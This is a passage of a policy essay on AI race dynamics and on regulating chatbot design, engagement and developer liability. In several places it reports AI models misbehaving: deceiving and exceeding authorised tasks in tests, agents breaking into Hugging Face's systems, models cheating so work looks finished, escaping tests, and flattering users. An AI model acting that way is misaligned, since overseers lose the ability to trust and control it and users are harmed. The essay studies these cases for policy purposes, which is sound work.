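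Twelve people out of thousands are too few to show what most staff think. The others' silence doesn't mean they approve, since some of those who leave may have signed agreements not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left OpenAI in 2024. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked for tools to slow automated AI development, which is better evidence that the worry is common.

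### Releases that companies held back

Delaying a release against its own commercial interest is stronger evidence of a company's care than publishing a principle. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision probably set it back by weeks rather than a full model generation.

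OpenAI had also held back work in the summer, after agents in its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

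InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. That OpenAI paused anyway counts against the simplest account of a race, in which a firm never waits unless it can see its rivals waiting.

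The restraint was limited, though. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. That summer the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that it had decided this independently of any safety incidents, so the delay is hard to interpret. The company also limited access to its Mythos model. Limiting access can keep a dangerous capability away from criminals, but it doesn't slow development, and the company can still earn money and learn from the customers it admits.

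### What experts and a case study add

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, a three-round expert survey, measured what experts expect, not what developers have done. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm from competitive dynamics, from negligible to catastrophic. The severity of 3.49 out of 5 and the 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm come from these answers.

Each of the 272 experts rated only the risks they considered themselves competent to judge, which left between 34 and 163 people for each risk. The raters were probably better informed as a result, but people who specialise in a risk may also be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Of the 826 people the researchers approached directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others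 volunteered.

The last round took place in November 2025, before Anthropic dropped its duty to pause and the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't reflect most of the events described above. The ratings are a reason to look closely at competition, but they don't add to the evidence about any particular company.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and press reports. "Ethics suppression" means that a company keeps its ethics staff and review procedures but they lose influence over decisions. It differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles mainly for show. For each company, Frimpong examined the formal ethics structures, their authority, the competitive pressure, the ability of staff to raise concerns, and the outcome.

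Frimpong found visible ethics structures at all four companies but concluded that they had less authority than their visibility suggested. At Google, for example, responsibility was spread across engineering, legal, policy and research teams, which made disputes harder to settle. Frimpong's account shows how a company can keep its review process while decisions move elsewhere.

The study can't establish that competition caused the weakened oversight, because Frimpong chose companies partly for their strong competition and known controversies. If ethics staff lost influence at 10 of 20 developers facing strong competition and at 10 of 20 facing little, competition would have made no difference. Yet a researcher who picked four firms known for both competition and controversy would find weakened oversight at all four.

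The timing is another difficulty, because Google parted with the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT started the current race. Frimpong concedes that conflict is less visible at Microsoft but still treats the company as part of the pattern. One person coded all the documents, without interviews or internal records, so another researcher might have read the same documents differently.

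Company disclosures can't supply the missing evidence. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic because they were not listed. Anthropic discusses the problem openly, and much of the evidence against the company comes from its own policy. If regulators punished companies for such openness, companies would disclose less.

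### Has competition made models better behaved?

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Will Rinehart of AEI (2026) argues that competition has moved AI development towards alignment. Rinehart accepts that pressure to release models could lead companies to skimp on testing, but contends that it has also given them powerful reasons to build better alignment tools. The main example is Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with another model to try to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage or help with misuse, and a separate model scores the results. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply during 2025, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress.

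Competition might plausibly push developers to make AI agents that do as asked more reliably, because a business that hands work to an agent wants this and will pay more for one it doesn't have to watch. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic similarly argue that more capable models mostly follow users' intentions better. But customer demand only gives developers a reason to fix faults that customers can see and want to avoid.

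| What the model does | Does the customer notice? | Who bears the harm? | What competition rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores instructions or writes broken code | Usually at once | The customer | A fix |
| Goes beyond its authorised task and deletes files | Usually, after the damage | The customer | A fix |
| Cheats so that a task looks finished | Often late or never | The customer | A fix only if someone checks the work |
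| Flatters the user | Often, and many like it | The user, family and friends | More flattery |
| Helps the user attack someone else | Yes, because the user asked for it | The victim | Fewer refusals |
| Escapes from a test before release | No customer is involved | Whoever owns the systems it enters | Little, unless the public finds out |

Rinehart's argument is strong for the first two rows. The faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 fall mostly in the first three rows, so the decision may be better evidence that customers' interests and safety coincided than that OpenAI made a sacrifice for the public. In the fifth row, the model is dangerous because it does what the customer asks. Companies still block some of these requests, out of conviction or for fear of lawsuits and regulators, but the customer making the request would rather they didn't.

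Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed Petri as an "alignment metric to hill-climb on", which means that developers adjust their models to improve the score. As with Google's training on written reasoning, the falling scores may therefore overstate how much behaviour has improved.

Total damage can also rise even if failures become rarer. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure does five times as much damage, the expected damage is two and a half times what it was. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not hold for much more capable models. A few months after the article appeared, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real systems.

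Rinehart makes an exception for xAI, Elon Musk's company, calling it "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market. Competition alone therefore doesn't produce well-behaved models. Differences in customers, leadership or staff may explain why some companies improved and one did not.

### The missing comparison

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rivals in 2026, so we can't tell from the record how long either would have tested its models without competition, or whether Anthropic would then have kept its duty to pause. A monopolist might test for longer because it had nobody to beat, or it might test less because unhappy customers couldn't leave and no safer product would expose its faults. Investors could press it for growth in either case.

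To better judge whether competition led a company to cut testing, a regulator could compare how the company tests similar models when a rival has just launched and when the market is quiet. If the company plans 30 days of testing for each model but cuts this to 15 only after rivals' launches, competition is the most likely cause. The models would have to be similar because a company may also respond to a rival with a small update that needs less testing.

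Anthropic's policy could provide another comparison. If the company gained a clear lead with a highly capable model, the policy would require it to delay until it could make a strong safety argument. If it delayed much longer in that position than in a close race, that would suggest that competition had shortened its delays in the close race.

Both comparisons depend on records that outsiders don't have: the original release date and testing plan, each change and the reason for it, and the names of those who asked for more time and those who refused it. Companies would need to write these down at the time, because a year later staff may not remember why a date changed.

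## Rules on what AI products may be optimised for

Lawmakers can require companies to keep such records and also to record the targets they use to train and manage their products. Stricter laws make a company measure its users' welfare, build in certain protections or stop using some techniques. All these rules act on the target itself, so they apply to a monopolist as much as to a company racing its competitors.

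### Disclosing the target

The EU's AI Act already contains a duty of this kind. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document "what the model is designed to optimise for" and show this to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The public doesn't see this documentation, and the duty covers the model more clearly than the business decisions around it. OpenAI could have described GPT-4o's training accurately without mentioning that the company preferred the "HH" version because more users came back.

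In *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, O'Reilly (2024) argues for mandatory disclosure of operating metrics, the figures managers use to run a business. His example is Amazon, where his team found that the most-clicked advertised products were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality and price. Amazon disputed the research. Figures on advertising might have revealed such a gap, which a description of the search algorithm would not have shown.

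A useful disclosure would list every measure that a company uses to train its model, choose between versions or set staff bonuses. An inspector could check the list against past decisions where one version had the better return rate and another scored higher on the company's measure of usefulness. If the company chose the version with the better return rate in at least nine of ten such cases, usefulness is probably not its main target. A company that gave both measures equal weight would do this only about 1% of the time.

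Disclosure is the cheapest of these tools and the least likely to damage a good product, but it has no effect unless someone with the power to act on the list reads it.

### Tracking users' welfare

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and now in force, comes close to requiring companies to track welfare. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

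The number of referrals is hard to interpret. An operator that reports 10,000 may have more users in crisis than one that reports 1,000, or it may recognise more of them. If the press treats a high number as a scandal, operators will have a reason to detect fewer such users.

To make the figure more useful, an auditor could send the chatbot messages from invented users in distress and count how often it recognises the distress. The operator could also survey a random sample of users some months after they joined, including those who had left, since people the product harmed may have stopped using it.

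### Design duties for companion chatbots

SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break "at least every three hours". An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to *SB 243*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft. The final law has neither this clause nor the draft's requirement for regular outside audits.

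The clause on unpredictable rewards was workable because an inspector can look for them. The wording on increased usage was much too broad, since a chatbot that gives better answers also encourages people to use it more.

In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's duties towards minors with a stricter law, SB 1119. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and that OpenAI publicly supported it. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications or long-term memory. Only a parent can change these settings, according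 to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

The duty to check ages begins in January 2027. From July, operators must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and submit to independent audits, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

Drafters of a rule against flattery must choose whether to define it by its purpose or effect, or by how it reads in context. The July version of the law defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). An inspector would have needed company records or an experiment to apply that definition. The signed law requires reasonable measures against praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context",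 as the National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING* describes it. An inspector can judge that from a transcript, but two inspectors may disagree about how much praise is proportionate, for example in response to a teenager's poem.

By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, three in force and nine due to start in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Ten of these states give minors extra protection, generally by requiring companies to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional dependence and techniques such as offering points for continued use. Connecticut instead forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A company that took every sensible precaution could still break that rule.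 California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

### Bans on manipulation and addictive features

The EU AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025, for adults as well as children. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique also impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

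These conditions make the ban better suited to a chatbot that tricks people out of their savings than to ordinary engagement tactics. Suppose a companion app tells a user who is leaving that it will be lonely, and the user stays for ten more minutes. A regulator could probably show that the message was manipulative and that it worked, but ten minutes is not a significant harm. The same message every night for a year might count as significant harm if the regulator could prove that the user lost sleep or friendships because of it.

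New York's new law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), requires no proof of harm. It bars operators from offering under-18s twelve "unsafe AI companion features", including flattery, claims to have emotions and encouragement to keep secrets. One clause covers outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The governor signed the bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

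New York's 2024 SAFE for Kids Act restricts personalised social media feeds and night-time notifications for under-18s unless a parent consents, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. California's AB 1709, signed on the same day as Adam's Law, bars social media platforms from giving under-16s features such as autoplay and personalised feeds. It targets features "intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use", as quoted in The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*. A knowing violation can cost up to $50,000 for each child affected.

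The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. But Congress was still doing little to regulate AI a year later, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). In the EU, the Commission consulted the public in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, which would address addictive design in consumer products more generally.

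### Turning "do not maximise engagement" into a rule

An inspector could not enforce a rule that said "do not maximise engagement". Almost any product could hold people's attention a little longer, so a company can always say it stopped short of the maximum.

New York's clause is meant to solve this by mentioning safety guardrails, but the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against the bill, calls the clause "vague and circular". The complaint about circularity is a good one, because if the guardrails are whatever the company has set for itself, a company with few guardrails has few that an output could supersede.

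The section on age checks in Meta's proposed settlement with US states in August 2026 is a better model. The settlement concerns claims that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children. It would allow Meta's system to mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, according to The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta director who testified against the company, praised the section because it measures "effectiveness, not effort" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff*, 2026).

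A rule on engagement can be as specific if it picks out behaviour that keeps people using a product without helping them. One candidate is pressing users to stay when they say goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues found to be common in companion apps. With illustrative figures, the rule might run as follows:

1. The operator gives the inspector its reward specifications, its instructions to the people or programs that rate answers, the results of every comparison between versions in the past year, and the targets that determine staff bonuses.
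2. Before releasing a new version to everyone, the operator gives it to a random group of adult users for four weeks, while a similar group keeps the current version.
3. An independent auditor examines one goodbye per user, with at least 5,000 from each group, and counts the replies that induce guilt, hint at something the user will miss or ignore the goodbye.
4. The operator may release the new version only if the 95% confidence interval for the increase (roughly, the range of increases that fit the data) lies entirely below 2 percentage points.
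5. The auditor applies the same limit to two other measures: how often each version endorses a harmful plan in scenarios the operator has not seen, and how many users say a month later that they regret the time they spent. A good result on one measure cannot make up for a bad result on another.
6. If a version fails, the operator must change it before running another trial.

The operator may still increase its return rate, as long as none of the three measures gets noticeably worse. The inspector uses the documents from the first step to decide what else to look for. For instance, if staff earn bonuses for longer conversations, the inspector should also check whether the chatbot has started to end every answer with a question.

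The fourth step puts the burden of proof on the company. Letting every version through unless the trial shows a statistically significant increase would reward companies for running trials too small to detect one. The table compares the two approaches when 5% of the current version's replies press users to stay. The harmful version raises this to 8%, and the harmless one leaves it at 5%.

| Rule and size of trial | Harmful version passes | Harmless version passes |
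|---|---|---|
| Release unless the trial shows an increase, 200 goodbyes per group | 77% | 97.5% |
| Release unless the trial shows an increase, 5,000 per group | Under 0.1% | 97.5% |
| Release only if the trial rules out a 2-point increase, 200 per group | 1% | 15% |
| Release only if the trial rules out a 2-point increase, 5,000 per group | Under 0.1% | Over 99% |

With the burden on the company, a small trial hurts the company itself, because even a harmless version would usually fail.

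The rule would still allow gradual increases. A version that raises the share by 1 point would pass more often than not, so a company that released one every month could add 12 points in a year. To prevent this, the auditor should also compare each version with a fixed one from the start of the scheme, or the rule should cap the share. A cap is essential where the share is already high, because a companion app that presses 40% of departing users to stay could otherwise keep doing so.

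A start-up may also have too few users to collect 5,000 goodbyes, which a company with millions of users can do in an afternoon. Regulators could let small operators use paid testers instead, although testers who know they are in a trial may not behave like lonely users. Products aimed at children would also need paid testers, because nobody should expose children to an untested version.

### How such rules go wrong

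Companies will optimise for a test that decides whether they can sell a product, so the auditor has to keep replacing the scenarios in the fifth step and disguise them as ordinary conversations. A company could also pass by luck if it ran enough trials. A version that raises the share by exactly 2 points has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, but a 40% chance if the company can run twenty and submit the best. The company should therefore have to register each trial before starting it and report all the results.

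Companies can also switch to a proxy that the rule doesn't list. Under Meta's settlement, teenagers get two hours a day across its apps by default, but messaging and long videos don't count towards the limit. Meta could comply and still keep teenagers on its apps for longer by steering them towards long videos. Legislators can let a regulator add to the list, as New York's attorney general may do for features that simulate companionship. The Business Council objects that this gives companies a "continuously moving compliance target". That is a real drawback, but if the list never changes, companies can easily see which substitutes it leaves open.

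Using several measures makes a switch harder, provided they can't offset one another. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes approving a system only if the lowest of its five scores, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, reaches the required level. A system that scored 95 on four of them and 20 on human control would average 80, which would pass a threshold of 70, but its lowest score would not. The scales need more work, because the proposal defines risk and third-party effects as amounts of harm, and a high score on those should count against a system.

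More measures also mean more false alarms. If a harmless product has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. A few measures with large samples are better than a long checklist.

Some rules prohibit useful features. New York's law forbids a chatbot from using health information that a minor shared in any earlier session. A chatbot would break the law if it remembered a 15-year-old's nut allergy when suggesting a recipe, or if it responded more carefully because a minor had mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before. The legislature could easily have made an exception for safety. Meta makes a similar complaint about AB 1709, arguing that it also uses personalisation to give teenagers age-appropriate content, according to KPBS's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Meta's argument is less convincing, because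 a platform can filter by age without ranking posts by what keeps each teenager scrolling.

Industry groups would prefer narrower laws. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) wanted New York to protect only children under 13, so that teenagers would keep their access to information. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork that is costly to follow and protects children poorly. Parental controls do little for a teenager whose parents never use them, but the warning about a patchwork is fair, because a company could satisfy California's flattery rule and still break New York's, which bans flattery without defining it.

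In the United States, courts may also strike down a rule as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's 2024 law on addictive feeds stand at a preliminary stage, but blocked the requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which it treated as a restriction on the content of speech. Meta has since agreed in its settlement to hide like counts for teenagers, so states can sometimes use settlements to secure measures that courts would block in a law.

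Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, the judge was not prepared to treat it as such. If other courts decide that it is protected, New York's bans on flattery and "personal opinions" will be much easier to challenge than California's limits on hours and notifications, because New York's bans depend on what the chatbot says. Drafters who want a rule to survive a challenge should regulate timing, defaults and records where these are enough.

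### Whether similar rules have changed behaviour

The new chatbot laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects, and the evidence from older rules on screens is mixed.

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of a personalised one for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, so a ban on personalised feeds would probably reduce use. But some of them spent more time on other apps, and the chronological feed showed them more content from untrustworthy sources. The participants were adults, and teenagers may respond differently.

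Time limits have a weaker record. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined billions of hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. Their data didn't identify which players were minors, so they could have missed a drop in heavy gaming among children. Even so, the result is reason to doubt that California's two-hour default will do much by itself.

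Australia went further and banned under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025, yet CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* cites reports that many teenagers still use them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argues that his state's approach is better because it regulates features instead of access. But AB 1709 protects only under-16s, so a teenager who passes for an adult also avoids its restrictions.

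A user who reaches the daily limit on one app can also switch to a rival's. For this reason, Meta's settlement requires it to extend its overnight block and tighten its daily limit if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). An independent auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents, but the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether the limits worked.

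The state chatbot laws offer a better opportunity because they start at different times. Researchers could compare how teenagers' use, sleep and requests for crisis help change in states whose laws begin in 2027 and in states without such a law. This would work only if companies kept the old version of their product in the states without a law, so regulators should ask them now which version each state will get.

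## Making developers pay for the harm they risk

A government can charge developers for the harm their products cause or might cause, instead of telling them how to design those products. Developers then have to weigh a cost that used to fall on other people, and they can choose the cheapest way to reduce it. The three main ways of charging developers differ in who sets the price.

| Tool | Who sets the price | When the developer pays |
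|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts, or the two sides in a settlement | After the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, through the premium | Before release and at each renewal |
| Tax on risk | The legislature or a regulator | Usually before any harm occurs |

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage to people who never use it, and two more months of testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent $2.5 million of harm on average. A developer that pays for none of the damage has no financial reason to do the testing, while one that pays for all of it will test if testing costs less than $2.5 million. Insurance and taxes create the same incentive only if the insurer or the regulator notices the extra testing and charges the developer less.

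The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a state report, favours liability partly because liability rises automatically with the risk and lets companies choose their own safeguards. The comment would let developers and their customers divide most responsibility by contract, but a contract can't settle who is responsible for harm to third parties who never agreed to it.

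### How much of the harm a developer should pay for

Choi and colleagues show why making developers pay for all the harm they cause can be too much, using the case of a single developer that must decide when to release a product.

Suppose the product has a chance *r* of being unsafe. A safe product earns the developer a profit *P* and gives users a consumer surplus *S*, the value they get beyond the price they pay. An unsafe one does total harm *H*, and the developer pays *L* of that in liability. Looking only at an immediate release:

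- the developer gains on average if (1 − *r*) × *P* is greater than *r* × *L*;
- society gains on average if (1 − *r*) × (*P* + *S*) is greater than *r* × *H*.

The two break even at the same risk if *P*/*L* = (*P* + *S*)/*H*, which rearranges to (*H* − *L*)/*L* = *S*/*P*. This means that the harm the developer doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, must equal consumer surplus divided by profit.

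If a product earns its developer a profit of 10 and gives consumers a surplus of 20, the developer receives a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. If the total harm would be 270, the developer's liability should be 90. The developer then releases the product immediately if the risk is below 10%, which is also society's limit. The rule still works if the developer can wait and test first, because each option is worth exactly a third as much to the developer as to society, so both rank the options in the same order.

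Full liability would lower the developer's limit to about 3.6%. At a risk of 5%, for example, an immediate release would bring society an expected gain of 15, but the developer would expect to lose 4. The developer would therefore wait for a test, and users would go without a product that was worth the risk.

The rule is hard to apply because consumer surplus is hard to measure and developers have reason to exaggerate it. The rule is also a poor guide when users misjudge a product. People may value a flattering chatbot that damages their friendships, so a regulator would have to count that damage as part of the harm. Nor does the rule determine how much victims should receive. If the developer pays for a third of the harm, victims will bear the rest unless someone else covers it.

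### Why liability may not stop a race

Even well-chosen liability may not be enough when the developer has a rival. In the two-firm game, a loss of 200 to each firm in a disaster produces a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms rush. If new liability raises each firm's loss to 400, the dilemma ends, because a firm then does better by waiting if its rival also waits. But both may still rush, because a firm that fears its rival will rush does better to rush too.

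Each firm would wait whatever the other did only if the loss exceeded 600, an increase of more than 400. A smaller increase is enough if courts charge only the firm whose model caused the disaster. Suppose that firm pays an extra 300, and each firm is equally likely to be the cause when both rush. A firm whose rival rushes then expects to lose 2.5 by rushing and nothing by waiting, so it waits. If the extra charge were 200, it would still rush.

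In Choi and colleagues' model, the right level of liability aligns society's interests with those of two firms that decide together, but firms that decide separately may still release early to gain a lead. Higher liability could offset this. In the earlier example with a 55% risk, identical flaws and an 80% share for an early firm, both firms would wait if the cost of an unsafe release rose from 1 to 1.4. But at that cost, a developer without rivals would hold back products with a risk between 42% and 50%, which it would have released under the original liability. The right level of liability therefore depends on how valuable a lead is, which a court has little means of finding out.

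Choi and colleagues instead suggest making a lead less valuable, for example through public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike. Where such measures fall short, they see a case for direct regulation based on risk. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) similarly finds that a tax equal to the harm corrects the externality but doesn't stop developers from rushing to be first, so a government would also need a minimum safety standard.

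### Taxes when regulators can't see what developers believe

The usual remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this remedy in the case where developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. They treat liability as a tax that developers pay after the harm occurs.

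In their model, making the developer pay for all the harm to others works if everyone agrees about the risk. This doesn't contradict the one-third rule, because they assume the developer charges users the most they would pay. Users then keep no surplus, so the developer should also pay in full under Choi and colleagues' rule.

Full liability can fail when a developer thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does, even if the developer would pay for all of it. Suppose a model would earn its developer 30 and do 1,000 of harm if it went wrong. The regulator puts the chance of that at 5%, so it expects 50 of harm, which is more than the model would earn. The developer puts the chance at 1%, expects to pay 10 and releases the model.

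A charge of 50 before release would stop this developer. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such advance taxes can lead to the right final release decision, but not to the right size of trial before it. In a trial, a developer gives the model to a limited number of users to learn about its risks. An optimistic developer expects the trial to end in a profitable release, so it will test on more people than the regulator would like. If the regulator wants 20,000 users in the trial, the same tax per user might lead an optimistic developer to choose 60,000 and a worried one 5,000. The regulator would need a different tax for each developer, based on what that developer believes. Asking developers what they believe wouldn't help, because each could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was.

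Their alternative has two stages:

1. The regulator allows a full release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it limits the trial to the size at which the value of learning more no longer justifies exposing more people.
2. After the trial, the regulator uses the results to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, because any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will want to test on as many people as the limit allows. A tax that took all revenue from users above the limit would have the same effect, so the result is an argument against an ordinary tax per user, not against all taxes.

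The model measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer is right about the risk and the regulator is wrong, the two-stage policy holds back a good product. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two broadly agree about the danger, and courts can enforce payment. The model also has only one developer and assumes that the developer can withdraw the product. If a release can't be reversed, the regulator can only permit or forbid it at the start.

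### Harms larger than a developer's assets

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $50 million, or 5% of the expected harm. Higher damages would make no difference, because $50 billion already bankrupts the company.

An advance tax of $1 billion would avoid this problem, since the company can afford it. But the regulator would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the tax would still not make trials the right size. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, limits on a developer's ability to pay don't affect the two-stage policy.

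The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe too large to insure. If there were 40 such accidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe, an extra $25 billion per accident would make up for what the developer couldn't pay after the catastrophe. The objection is that juries would have to guess that ratio, and a wrong guess could ruin a company over a minor accident. The method also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first.

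Compulsory insurance would put money aside before a disaster. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that an October 2026 panel discussed a version modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, nuclear operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, they all contribute to a shared fund. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability beyond that.

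A shared fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety. But it resembles the version of the two-firm game in which both firms pay no matter which one caused the disaster, and in that version each firm may still rush out of fear. The fund would also be small, because there are only a few frontier developers. If five of them contributed $10 billion each, the fund would cover 5% of a $1 trillion loss. A limit on liability would leave developers with no financial reason to prevent harm above the limit, so a government that sets one should charge them for the risk it takes on.

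### Causes that are hard to prove

A person suing for negligence generally has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the injury. Keith's account of the panel lists cases where this is hard: a user may have told an AI agent to do something wrong, several parties may have modified an open-source model, or no person may have intended what the agent did.

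If victims can prove their case only a quarter of the time, developers pay for a quarter of the harm. Courts could compensate by multiplying damages by four, but they would need to know what share of cases never succeed. With the profit and surplus in the example above, developers would pay the right amount if they paid full damages in one case out of three. Weak enforcement can therefore be strong enough, but only by chance, so it is a poor way to set the price.

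Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that a developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would apply this rule to frontier developers whose models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not use the defence that the AI acted on its own. Victims could claim the full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model's dangerous capabilities or deployment, and the developers would then divide the damages among themselves.

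Developers would still gain from taking care, because careful ones should have fewer accidents to pay for. The usual objection is that careful and careless developers would pay alike, but they would do so only after the same accident. Courts would also avoid having to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field where practice changes every few months, but they would still have to establish that the model caused the harm.

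A more serious objection is that the bill would probably lead some developers to stop releasing open-weight models. For five years after release, they would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified copies that they can't recall. Stopping these releases might prevent some disasters, but it would also remove one of the ways Choi and colleagues suggest to make a lead less valuable. The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, so one that built an equally dangerous model with less computing would be exempt.

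Better records would help establish causation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that comprehensive documentation makes oversight easier and reduces the liability of responsible developers. A company that can show what it tested has a better defence. But a company that knows it was careless has an incentive not to keep records, so the law would have to specify what to record and penalise gaps.

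### Insurers without loss data

Insurers usually set premiums from years of past claims, which don't yet exist for AI agents. Many instead rely on simulated tests of how often a system makes mistakes, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. These tests give developers a commercial reason to pass an outside check. However, when premiums depend on a test, developers can optimise for the test rather than for safety, as with any safety measure that becomes a target.

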